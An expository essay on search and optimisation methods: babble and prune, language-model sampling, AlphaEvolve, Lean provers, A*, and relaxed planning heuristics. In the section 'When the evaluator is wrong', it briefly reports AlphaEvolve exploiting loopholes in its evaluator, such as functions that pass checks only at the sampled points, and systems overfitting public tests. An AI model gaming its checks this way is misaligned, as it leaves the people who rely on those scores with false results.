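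The burglar who hears clicks and the burglar who tries every combination both end up with 33 bits, the first after a hundred tries and the second after billions. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure leaves out the number of tries. That is a fair objection if someone uses it to compare methods, but the omission is useful here because bits then measure only how narrow the target is. The number of tries needed for each bit depends on the planner's method.

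Bits measure a solution's rank, which can differ a lot from its value. A contributor to the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* imagines a problem where half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of a possible 1. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and a hundred more can add at most 0.01. The number of bits also depends on the baseline. A menu in the best tenth of all 9,000 scores 3.3 bits, but it may score only one bit against the menus this cook usually writes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 review of several such measures, represents the baseline as a default distribution, which is what would be expected if the planner did nothing or took some standard action.

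### Small steps in many dimensions

A planner can make a random change to the current plan, keep it if the plan improves and undo it if not, rather than starting afresh each time. Wentworth compares this to how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. It swims in some direction, carries on if the food gets more concentrated, and otherwise tries another direction. This works well in a puddle, which has only three dimensions.

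Wentworth then considers a slope with *n* dimensions. One direction leads straight downhill, and the other *n* − 1 directions, at right angles to it, are flat. A searcher who tries one step in each direction takes *n* steps but makes only one step of progress. This wastes half the effort in two dimensions and 99.9% of it in a thousand. An engineer who improved a bridge this way would alter hundreds or thousands of sound struts before finding the one that fails under load.

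One reader objected that a bacterium does not swim along one axis at a time. A step in a random direction moves it a little along every axis, and in *n* dimensions the downhill part is typically about 1/√*n* of the step's length. In a thousand dimensions that is about 3%, roughly thirty times Wentworth's figure. Wentworth accepted the mathematics but thought it rarely applied. It suits a bacterium, whose effort depends on how far it swims. An engineer must spend effort testing each design, however small the change, and has no natural scale for comparing a millimetre of steel with a number of rivets.

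Either way, high dimension slows random steps far less than it slows guessing whole plans. Taking a thousand steps where one would do is slow, but guessing a thousand features at once, each with a 50% chance of being right, would take about 10³⁰¹ candidates.

A planner can avoid most of the remaining wasted tests by examining how a design produces its result. A planner who can only test whole designs has to try *n* small changes, one for each adjustable parameter, to learn the slopes, meaning how much each parameter affects the result. Backpropagation, the method that computes these slopes when training neural networks, works backwards through the steps of the calculation and finds all *n* slopes with about as much computation as a few evaluations. Similarly, an engineer who sees which strut buckled can tell where the design failed without testing a change to every part.

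### What iteration repairs, and when it fails

For the 40-feature plan, a planner can start from a random candidate with 20 features right, change one feature at random, and keep the change only if the score rises. Repeating this produces a perfect plan after about 144 tries on average, compared with 10¹² for blind generation. The planner still chooses its changes blindly, and it needs fewer tries only because the score rises with each correct feature, which lets it keep every correct feature it finds.

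If the score stays at zero until all 40 features are right, a plan with 39 correct features scores the same as one with none, and the planner again needs about 10¹² tries. Between these extremes, the number of tries depends on how many features must be right together before the score rises. If the features come in eight groups of five, and each complete group earns a point, solving the groups one at a time takes about 256 tries. With two groups of twenty, it takes about two million.

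Wentworth gives the evolution of eyes as an example of the same effect. Suppose an eye needs three mutations in a fixed order, and 100,000 mutations are possible at each step. If the first two bring no benefit, a lineage has one chance in 10¹⁵ of making the right three in a row. If each is useful enough to persist once it appears, the expected number of mutations is about 300,000. The benefit of a partial eye can be small, since its main effect is to preserve mutations that lead towards a full eye.

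Changes that bring no immediate improvement can still help if the search can keep them. In a toy model of evolution that rewards longer-lived patterns, the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* finds that many mutations leave the result unchanged, and that these neutral mutations are critical because they let single changes build up into larger ones that improve it. A search can therefore cross a flat stretch if it is short or has many ways across. But the search gets no guidance while it drifts, so a long stretch with a single exit is nearly as bad as the silent lock.

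A score can also change without being informative. Ashby observed that when small changes to a plan make only small changes to its score, testing a few plans reveals a good deal about similar plans. When the score changes arbitrarily, the only way to find the best plan is to try every combination. In aircraft design, strength and lightness mostly vary smoothly with the dimensions, so designers can move fairly directly towards a good compromise. But near the speed of sound the behaviour of the air changes abruptly, and the search takes much more work.

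## Problems on which the model is accurate

Generating many candidates and filtering them is sometimes the right way to solve a problem. It helps if the plan space is small or has few dimensions, checks are easy and reliable, nobody knows a structure that a cleverer method could exploit, and the generator already succeeds fairly often. A problem rarely meets all of these conditions. Even blind generation works if the space is small enough and checks are easy, but a large space needs a good generator.

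The Game of 24 has a small plan space. The player has to make 24 from four given numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. Two numbers can produce at most six results, because they have one sum, one product, two differences and two quotients. There are six ways to choose the first pair, three to choose the second and one to choose the last, so there are at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete lines of play. A laptop can try them all in well under a second.

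Researchers also use this game to test language models, for which the same space is quite large. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Hamm and Ajanovic (2026) counted an average of 3,698 positions in the full tree. A model that works through the tree in words needs at least one call for each position, so an exhaustive search is slow and expensive. They calculated that a search could drop 88% of the positions for lack of novelty and still reach 24. Whether a space counts as small therefore depends on how much time and money each candidate takes.

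### Drawing many answers from a language model

*Repeated sampling* means drawing many answers to the same question from a language model. It is babble and prune with only one round, and the candidates are far from random guesses. It suits programming because a computer can run each candidate program on test cases.

In *Planning in Natural Language Improves LLM Search for Code Generation* (2025), Wang, Cassano and colleagues measured how much generating more programs helps on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems. They used problems from May to September 2024 to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. The standard measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* programs passes every test. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, pass@*k* rose from 41% with one program to 61% with 200. Three other models gained between 12 and 15 percentage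 points.

That is a modest gain for 200 times the work. If GPT-4o had a 41% chance on every problem, five programs would include a correct one 93% of the time, and 200 would almost always include one. But its chance varied widely between problems. With a 1% chance per program, 200 programs include a correct one 87% of the time, and with a 0.1% chance, only 18% of the time. GPT-4o's chance was probably well below 1% on most of the problems it failed to solve in 200 tries.

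Wang and colleagues blame a lack of variety among the programs, many of which were near-duplicates that shared the same mistaken idea. They suspect that the later stages of training reduce variety by rewarding a single right answer. In many cases, a model that had been through those stages did much better than the original model when each had one try, but did no better, or even worse, when each had many.

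The pass@*k* figures also depend on having tests. Someone with 200 of GPT-4o's programs and no way to test them could only pick one at random, and would succeed 41% of the time, the same as if GPT-4o had written only one.

### Searching over plans in words

Wang and colleagues thought that the model should vary its ideas instead of its code, and ran two experiments to see how much the idea matters. In one, they used a language model to turn programs that had passed the tests into short descriptions of the solutions. They gave these descriptions to GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, and asked it to write the programs. Even a description of about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate considerably.

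In the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote five sketches of a solution for each of 75 problems that it solved sometimes but not always, then wrote 25 programs from each sketch. The programs from a given sketch tended either nearly all to pass or nearly all to fail, so writing more programs from a bad sketch rarely helps.

They tried two ways of generating more ideas. In IdeaSearch, the model describes a solution in words and a separate copy of the model turns the description into code. PlanSearch is more elaborate:

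1. The model writes a few observations about the problem, usually three to six, such as a suggestion to use binary search.
2. The procedure forms every possible set of at most two observations, including the empty set. Four observations give 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 sets.
3. The model derives new observations from each set, and the procedure combines these in the same way.
4. For each combination, the model describes a solution in words. It then writes another on the assumption that the first is wrong.
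5. The model turns each description into pseudocode and then into a Python program, which the computer tests.

This usually produced 300 to 400 programs per problem. Many of the observations could be false without mattering much, because they were meant to make the model consider different approaches. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems solved.

| Model | 1 program | 200 programs | 200 with IdeaSearch | 200 with PlanSearch |
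|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 70.4 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.3 |

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changing what the model varied improved results more than increasing the number of programs from one to 200. PlanSearch uses more computation per program, but Wang and colleagues report that it also performs better at equal total computation if that total is large enough.

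The test of this explanation used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether pairs of programs used the same idea. The diversity score is the share of pairs judged to use different ideas. Across the models and methods, a higher score went with a larger gain from 200 tries. This fits the explanation, but the evidence comes from a handful of models and depends on GPT-4o-mini's judgement of what counts as the same idea.

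Variety often lowered the success rate of a single program, because a model that spreads its guesses over more ideas makes its most likely guess less often. The variety is therefore worthwhile only for someone who has tests to filter the programs. PlanSearch also barely improved the results of o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Today's leading models reason this way too, so its result is probably the best guide to how much PlanSearch would help them.

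### AlphaEvolve

AlphaCode, a 2022 system from DeepMind, searched over entire programs for programming contests. FunSearch, which the company's researchers described in *Nature* in January 2024, repeatedly fed earlier programs back to a small language model. It changed one function of up to 20 lines at a time and needed millions of samples. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can change whole files of several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples.

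The user supplies a complete program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also supplies the evaluator, a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with some others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions.
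3. A language model proposes edits to the parent.
4. The system applies the edits, which gives a new candidate.
5. The evaluator runs the candidate and scores it.
6. The system stores the candidate and its scores in the database.

The original version used two of Google's models as generators, a fast one to produce many candidates and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions. The evaluator can start with easy tests and drop candidates that fail them before running those that take more computation. Because the loop needs relatively few candidates, a user can spend around 100 hours of computing time on each. The database is designed to keep a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so the pruning is less strict than in the classic loop.

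One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. For matrices of complex numbers, nobody had found a comparable method with fewer in 56 years, until AlphaEvolve found one with 48. Its candidates were programs that search for such methods. It started from a standard one that uses gradient descent and arrived at a much better one through 15 rounds of edits.

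Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain why this arrangement works. Calling a language model is far slower than making a small random change to a mathematical object, so a system that asked the model for one object at a time would do worse than brute force whenever objects could be scored quickly. In AlphaEvolve's search mode, the model writes a program that has, say, 100 seconds to improve on the best object so far. One slow call can then start a fast search through millions of objects. The outer loop generates a few thousand well-informed candidates, and the inner loop quickly generates a huge number of others.

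Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Some of the improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. The previous record was 592. Google also used it to write a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres, and scored the candidates on a simulator. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle.

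In all these cases, the evaluator is code that returns a number, and even a slight improvement is useful. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it did best on constructions that were within reach of known mathematics but that nobody had taken the time to find. They thought it was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea.

### How much the loop adds

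Novikov and colleagues tested a version without the loop, giving the language model the same starting program every time. This version did clearly worse on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and the touching spheres. But other researchers have found that much simpler methods can compete with systems of this kind.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, took nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and gave each method a budget of $20 per problem. Since AlphaEvolve is not publicly available, they compared their methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative. Plain repeated sampling did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. A slightly more elaborate method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, did at least as well on six. It used scores only to pick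 the winner at the end. Because of the cost, they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so these counts are rough.

On four of the nine problems, the second method also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results. The main exception was the touching spheres problem, where both simple methods reached only 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so this gap cannot show how much of its success came from the loop.

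How people set up a problem can matter more than the search method. For one of the nine problems, an inequality from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested got the same result. They then reformulated the problem to allow a larger class of functions that was also easier to search. Every method then reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget, an improvement roughly twenty times as large. Expert hints also helped on a problem about packing circles into a square, where ShinkaEvolve found the best known arrangement in all three runs with hints in the prompt and in one of three without them.

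Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points that contain most of a line through every point of a finite grid. Its first constructions were much worse than the best known one. After the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, it soon found much smaller sets and eventually matched the known result.

Setting up a mathematical problem for AlphaEvolve usually took no more than a few hours. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months finding which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. Both can be true because a well-known mathematical problem usually comes with a precise goal, while other users may have to work out what they want as the results come in.

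A better language model produces better candidates but costs more. On one fairly simple problem, Georgiev and colleagues needed about twice as many calls with a cheap model as with one that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. The cheap model therefore cost much less overall, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in weaker ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

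In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-like systems on mathematical and programming problems, each with 100 rounds. They traced each winning program back through its parents to the starting program. The typical chain had six steps in mathematics and four in programming, so the great majority of candidates contributed nothing directly to the winner. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same chain. A planner that remembered why it had rejected something would waste less effort adding it back.

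The breakthroughs did not depend much on lucky samples. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a run had found a new best program and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically scored about three-quarters as well as the original. Much of the progress was already in the prompt, which contained the results of earlier rounds.

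Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned only the numbers in them, using Bayesian optimisation, which uses past scores to choose which settings to test next. With 24 evaluations, this matched or beat the run's final result in 13 of 15 cases. Once only a few numbers remain to be adjusted, a specialised method that exploits the problem's structure is more efficient than asking a language model for new programs.

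### When the evaluator is wrong

A search that tries thousands of candidates is good at finding mistakes in its evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes instead of solving the problem. For example, a problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator may check only certain points. A function that dips below zero between those points can still get an excellent score.

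An evaluator can also be correct but too narrow. In the programming contests that Pelleriti and colleagues used, the systems could see their scores on public tests, but separate private tests decided the result. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, meaning that their public gains did not carry over to the private tests. On one problem, two systems improved their public scores, but on the private tests one gained 1,606 rating points and the other lost 1,610.

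If the evaluator is noisy, a search can favour candidates that scored well by chance. Suppose a hundred candidates are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of three points. The top candidate will then seem about 7.5 points better than average. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem when they used search to design *scaffolds* (programs that make a series of calls to a language model) for answering mathematics competition questions. They scored each scaffold by running it on the questions three times. When they ran the winners ten times, the scores fell, and all the automatically designed scaffolds did worse than a simple majority vote among five or ten answers.

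Majority voting uses repeated sampling without checking whether each answer is correct. It works for questions with a short numerical answer, because a computer can easily identify which answers match, but it fails if the model's most common answer is wrong.

Even an accurate evaluator may give the search too little guidance. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that every pair touches, AlphaEvolve could have scored each arrangement by the number of touching pairs. Georgiev and colleagues instead used a score based on the distances between the cylinders, which gave credit for near misses, and the search was faster and more successful.

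### Machine-checked proofs

A computer checks every step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean, which makes the evaluator exceptionally trustworthy. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which a language model proposes Lean proofs and revises them using the checker's messages. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, and no special training for the task, the service proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, which is based on a difficult North American undergraduate competition. It also completed 850 of 866 tasks that involved proving programs correct. Generating proofs took 86% of the running time and checking them took 9%.

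Lean's error messages can show where a proof went wrong, whereas the classic evaluator only accepts or rejects a candidate. The generator can then repair the faulty part and keep the rest, like a burglar who can feel which dials of a combination lock are correct and only has to turn the others.

The generator succeeds far less often on open research problems. According to Aarhus University, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (about 2.5%), including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A low success rate is tolerable when the check is as reliable as Lean's, because failed attempts cost money but do not produce false theorems.

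The full version of AlphaProof Nexus does much more than generate and test candidates. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes it as an AlphaEvolve-style search over proof sketches, which are Lean files that may leave some steps unproved. Language models modify the sketches and can pass individual unproved steps to AlphaProof, a specialised prover. The system shares AlphaProof's results across sketches and stops when a sketch has no unproved steps left and passes a final check.

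The basic version of AlphaProof Nexus, which simply alternates between generating and checking, solved the same nine Erdős problems as the full version, but cost more on the hardest ones. A chart in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* compares the versions on six of the nine. Every version had a high success rate on the easier problems. On harder ones, the full version sometimes needed fewer attempts, but the basic version also succeeded with a large enough budget. The comparison covers only problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, so it cannot show whether a better search method would help with the other 344.

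Costs are also easy to understate when many attempts fail. *h1* (2026), which compares another proving system with AlphaProof Nexus, adds up the cost of all parallel attempts, including failures, until one succeeds. Groups of attempts that never succeed count towards the failure rate but not the average cost of a proof, so the study also reports the average spending over all groups. On Erdős problem 125, every attempt by h1 hit Lean's time limit, so the check was still trustworthy but too slow to give an answer.

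## Planning with constraints, subproblems and relaxed problems

A planner that generates complete plans has to generate bad ones too. It can avoid most of them by working instead on a constraint that every plan must meet, a subproblem such as one stretch of a route, or an easier version of the problem. Wentworth had these methods in mind when objecting that "search" need not mean babble and prune.

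### A trip to the grocery store

Wentworth's main example is a person planning a trip to buy groceries. There are a dozen stores around town, so one will probably be close to wherever the person is, and the choice of store can wait. Their calendar is nearly full, so they look for a free slot first. Once they have found one, they can pick a store near whatever they are doing before or after it. Then they remember that frozen food has to go straight into the freezer, so they need a slot just before they go home, probably late in the day.

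A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. The calendar is a *taut* constraint, because it rules out most options, and location is a *slack* one, because it rules out few.

To see how much each step achieves, suppose there are 12 stores, each open 14 hours a day and reachable by five driving routes. That gives 98 hourly slots in a week, so there are 98 × 12 × 5 = 5,880 possible plans.

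| Step | Plans left |
|---|---|
| Start | 5,880 |
| Check the calendar, which has six free slots | 360 |
| Keep the two slots that come just before going home | 120 |
| Choose one of the two, Thursday at six | 60 |
| Choose the nearest store | 5 |
| Choose a way of driving there | 1 |

The person considers only one complete plan, the one they finish with. Checking the calendar removes 5,520 plans without anyone having to think of them first. "Thursday at six" is part of 60 plans, and the person can accept or reject all 60 together.

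The order of the steps matters. Suppose only three of the 12 stores are close enough in each of the two usable slots. Someone who chooses the time first can always find a store to go with it, but someone who first chooses a store at random has only about a 44% chance that it is close enough in either slot, and otherwise has to try another.

Details left until later can overturn earlier choices. If the boot of the car is full of camping gear, for example, the plan for Thursday at six may fail for a reason the person had ignored. Leaving details until later saves work only if this seldom happens.

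Wentworth thinks that people do most of this reasoning subconsciously. The example describes how planning seems to go and isn't based on an experiment, but the arithmetic holds whether or not people plan this way. *Searching for Search* gives a similar example from chess, where a player may look for threats because any successful plan has to deal with them. The player is still considering candidates of a sort, but they are threats rather than sequences of moves.

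### Bottlenecks and chunks

A *subproblem* is a smaller problem whose solution forms part of the solution to the whole, and a *bottleneck* is a subproblem that every solution must pass through. Wentworth illustrated both with children's mazes in an earlier post. In one maze, a chain of connected walls with a single gap separates Pinocchio from his school, so every route goes through the gap. He can therefore look for a route to the gap and a route from the gap to the school separately. If each half has 300 possible routes, he has to check at most 600 half-routes instead of 90,000 complete routes. The burglar who could check two halves of a lock separately reduced his search in the same way.

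Knowing about a bottleneck helps most when the planner would not have found it anyway. Someone who walks straight towards the exit will soon find a gap on the way, but may take a long time to find one far off to the side. Wentworth therefore describes the ideal bottleneck as the subproblem that is hardest for the planner's existing heuristics. A programmer looks for such a bottleneck in a slow program by timing each part, and then works on the slowest.

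Wentworth also wrote that searching for the gap first and then the exit would do at least as well as searching the whole maze at once. Knowing the bottleneck does help on average, but a reader pointed out that it doesn't always, because someone could build a maze where heading for the gap leads into a longer path than heading for the exit does.

A planner can also use a bottleneck to decide where not to search. In another maze, Anna is looking for her sister Elsa, and both are on the same side of a wall with one gap. If Anna goes through the gap, she will have to come back the same way, so she can ignore the half of the maze on the other side.

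Both uses depend on the walls and hardly at all on where the journey starts or ends. In *Gears-Level Models are Capital Investments*, a 2019 post, Wentworth points out that the shortest path between any two points either starts and ends on the same side of the chain or passes through the gap. Finding the chain may take as long as solving the maze, so it isn't worth doing for a single journey. Suppose finding it takes ten minutes and cuts each journey from ten minutes to four. One journey then takes 14 minutes in total instead of ten, but two take 18 instead of 20, and every further journey saves six minutes.

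*Chunking* extends the idea to several regions. Wentworth coloured Pinocchio's maze so that the start was in a yellow region and the school in an orange one. The only way from yellow to orange was through green, so Pinocchio could ignore the blue region. He could first plan the sequence of colours and then find a path within each region. Wentworth believes that people find their way around the world like this, with a mental map of five or six levels.

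Chess provides some evidence that experts use chunks. Strong players remember board positions better than novices do, apparently because they store familiar groups of pieces as single units. *Searching for Search* notes that they lose this advantage completely when the pieces are arranged at random. Their chunks leave out most possible arrangements, which saves effort only because those arrangements rarely occur in real games.

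One reader of the maze post doubted that other problems divide so neatly. The reader gave the example of a topology exercise, which was to show that after removing a finite number of points from a space of three or more dimensions, every loop in what remains can still shrink to a point. In exercises like this, the reader rarely found a bottleneck as severe as a single gap in a wall, and usually could not divide a problem into chunks until it was nearly solved. Most of the work was clarifying the question and reasoning forwards from what was given and backwards from the goal. The reader found bottlenecks just as hard to spot in open-ended research questions, and suspected that programs and factories are special because they already consist of separate steps.

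Wentworth replied that these methods suit textbook problems, whose wording has already narrowed the search to a small space. He thought they would be too slow in a large space with few solutions, although many would still be necessary steps.

A rough calculation supports the point about speed. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, with three options at each. Reasoning only forwards means exploring up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Reasoning five steps from each end and looking for a match means exploring 2 × 3⁵ = 486. But for a proof of 40 steps, working from both ends still means exploring about seven billion, so Wentworth is probably right that hard problems need something better. This doesn't show that hard problems contain bottlenecks, or that anyone can find them before solving the problem, so the reader's experience with research questions is still relevant evidence.

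### Counting junctions instead of routes

The standard methods for finding a path do not need a bottleneck or list complete routes. Suppose a driver in a city with a regular street grid has to go ten blocks east and ten blocks north. Every shortest route has ten steps in each direction, and the routes differ only in the order of the steps, so there are 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 of them. But the grid has only 11 × 11 = 121 junctions. With 20 blocks each way, there are about 138 billion shortest routes and 441 junctions. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives both route counts in its entry *Central binomial coefficients*.

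*Shortest-path Diagrams* explains that a person can count the routes without drawing them by writing at each junction the number of ways to reach it. The driver can arrive only from the west or the south, so each number is the sum of the numbers at those two neighbours.

Finding the fastest route works almost the same way when some streets are slower than others. At each junction, the planner compares the best time via the western neighbour with the best time via the southern one and keeps the shorter. This takes 441 short calculations on the larger grid, whereas listing every route at a million a second would take about 38 hours.

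The method is safe because if a fastest route passes through a junction, its first part must be a fastest way to get there. Otherwise, the driver could swap in a faster one. In the smaller grid, 252 routes lead to the middle junction and 252 lead from it to the destination, so 63,504 complete routes pass through it. By keeping only the best route to the junction, the planner discards 63,252 of them without generating them.

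This works only if the rest of the journey does not depend on how the driver reached the junction. Suppose the driver has ten errands to run along the way. Two routes to the same junction may leave different errands to run, so the planner has to treat them as leading to different situations. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of completed errands, so the 121 junctions become up to 123,904 situations. With 30 errands, there could be about 130 billion.

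### How A* works

The method just described examines every junction, including those in unpromising directions. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced A* (pronounced "A star"), which uses an estimate to decide where to look next. For each place *n* it calculates a total:

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

Here *g*(*n*) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to *n*, and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the cost from *n* to the goal. The algorithm then runs as follows:

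1. Put the start on a list of open places.
2. Take the place with the smallest total off the list.
3. If it is the goal, stop.
4. Otherwise calculate the totals of its neighbours, and add to the list any that are new or that now have a cheaper route. Go back to step 2.

In the grid below, a walker starts at C1 and wants to reach G1, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right. E1 and E2 are walls. The estimate *h* is the number of columns plus the number of rows between a square and the goal, ignoring walls. The squares show *g* + *h*, except for the blank ones, which A* never reaches.

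| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | 2 + 6 | 3 + 5 | 4 + 4 | 5 + 3 | 6 + 2 |
| **2** | | 2 + 6 | 1 + 5 | 2 + 4 | wall | 6 + 2 | 7 + 1 |
| **1** | 2 + 6 | 1 + 5 | 0 + 4 (start) | 1 + 3 | wall | 7 + 1 | 8 + 0 (goal) |

A* takes C1 first and then D1, both with a total of 4, and runs into the wall. It then takes the three squares with a total of 6, which are D2, C2 and B1, though B1 lies in the wrong direction. Only squares with a total of 8 are left. A common rule is to break ties by choosing the smallest estimate, which here means D3. From there A* goes through the gap at E3 and then through F3, F2 and F1 to the goal.

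A* takes 11 squares off the list in all. If the estimate were zero everywhere, it would take all 19 open squares, because every square except the goal is fewer than eight steps from the start. If the estimate were perfect, it would take only the nine squares on one shortest route.

The eight-step route is certain to be a shortest one because the estimate is *admissible*, meaning that it never exceeds the true number of steps remaining. Suppose A* had found a nine-step route to the goal while an eight-step route existed. Until A* completes the eight-step route, the list always contains a square on that route that A* has reached in the fewest possible steps. The total for that square is the number of steps taken to reach it plus an estimate that is not too high, so it is at most 8. A* always takes the square with the smallest total, so it would take this square before taking the goal with a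 total of 9. The same reasoning applies to the next square on the route, and so on to the end.

An estimate that is too high can break the guarantee. If an error raised D3's total to 12 and another route took ten steps, A* would return the ten-step route and stop.

An estimate of zero is admissible too, so admissibility alone does not make a search fast. The estimate should be as high as possible without exceeding the true value. Hart and colleagues also proved, under a mild assumption about the estimates, that A* examines the fewest places needed to guarantee an optimal route.

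### Getting an estimate from an easier problem

The estimate in the grid came from ignoring the walls. This is *problem relaxation*, which means ignoring some constraints, solving the easier problem, and using the result to guide work on the full one. Every route that works with the walls in place also works without them, so removing the walls cannot make the shortest route longer. In any problem, dropping a constraint never rules out a plan, so the best plan for the relaxed problem is at least as good as the best plan for the real one. Hart and colleagues gave the example of using the distance by air as an estimate of the distance by road.

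The person planning the grocery trip also relaxes the problem, by thinking only about time at first. They keep the relaxed solution, a slot on Thursday, and add the other constraints to it, whereas A* uses only the length of its relaxed solution.

Wentworth uses relaxation to show that a planner can have one general method for producing specialised heuristics as needed. This answers the objection that a planner needs a new set of heuristics for every kind of task, because efficient search needs heuristics and most of them are specialised. Distance to the goal, for example, is useful for finding a route but not for moderating an online debate. Leon Lang commented that "relax the problem" may not be a clear instruction, because a planner must already see the problem as a set of separate constraints and know which to drop. In the grid, dropping the walls gives a useful estimate that is easy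 to calculate, but dropping the rule that the walker moves one square at a time would make every goal one step away.

Automated planners avoid part of this difficulty because their problems come in a standard form. Each action has lists of the facts that must be true beforehand, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. The last of these is called the delete list. A program can relax any such problem by ignoring all the delete lists, so that any fact that is true stays true.

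Suppose a van at home has to fetch a parcel from a shop. The real plan has four actions: drive to the shop, load the parcel, drive home and unload it. In the relaxed problem, the van still counts as being at home after it drives to the shop, so it can unload the parcel at home without driving back. The relaxed plan has three actions, and the planner uses three as its estimate of the real plan's length.

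*The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2001) describes FF, a planner built around this idea. An earlier planner, HSP, used the same relaxation but counted the actions for each goal separately. If a cook wants tea and coffee and both need boiling water, HSP counts two actions for each drink and gets four. FF builds a relaxed plan in which the cook boils the water once, and gets the correct answer of three. It also uses the relaxed plan to choose which actions to try first.

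FF can find a relaxed plan quickly, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. To stay fast, FF uses a relaxed plan that may be longer than necessary. Its estimate of the number of steps to the goal can therefore exceed the true number, so FF does not guarantee a shortest plan.

FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner at an international competition in 2000. At the 2004 competition, according to *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*, 12 of the 13 planners that did not aim for the best possible plan used estimates based on relaxed plans.

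### Heuristics written by language models

A relaxed problem that ignores harmful effects is a poor guide when those effects are the main difficulty. Spanner is a standard set of test problems in which a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, picking up spanners to tighten the nuts there. Each spanner works only once, and a worker who walks past too many cannot go back for them. In the relaxed problem, a single spanner can tighten every nut and the worker is still at every place they have been, so the worker cannot get stuck at the gate with too few spanners.

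In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked language models to write better estimates for Spanner and seven other *domains*, or families of similar problems. They gave the model a description of the domain, two example tasks and some sample code, and asked 25 times for a Python function that estimates how many actions remain. They tried each function on training tasks and kept the best. The planner then used that function for every test task in the domain without calling the model again.

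With functions written by DeepSeek R1, the planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 using FF's estimate in the same software. In Spanner it solved 70 of 90. A much faster planner solved 30 with each of six traditional estimates, no more than an unguided search solved. The new functions were not better in every domain. In Floortile, for example, the planner solved four tasks with them and ten with FF's estimate.

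The procedure is one round of babble and prune in which the candidates are heuristics rather than plans. A good heuristic remains useful after the babbling has stopped, even on much larger tasks. In Blocksworld, where the planner rearranges stacks of blocks, the largest training task had 29 blocks and the largest test task had 488. A bad heuristic wastes time but cannot produce an invalid plan, because the planner enforces the rules. The study's model calls cost about $7 in total.

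Testing a function on examples cannot show that it never exceeds the true cost, so these functions do not guarantee a shortest plan. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each function together with a proof that Lean could check. The proof must show that the estimate is zero when the goal has been reached and that no action lowers the estimate by more than the action costs. Every plan has to bring the estimate down to zero, so it must cost at least as much as the estimate at the start.

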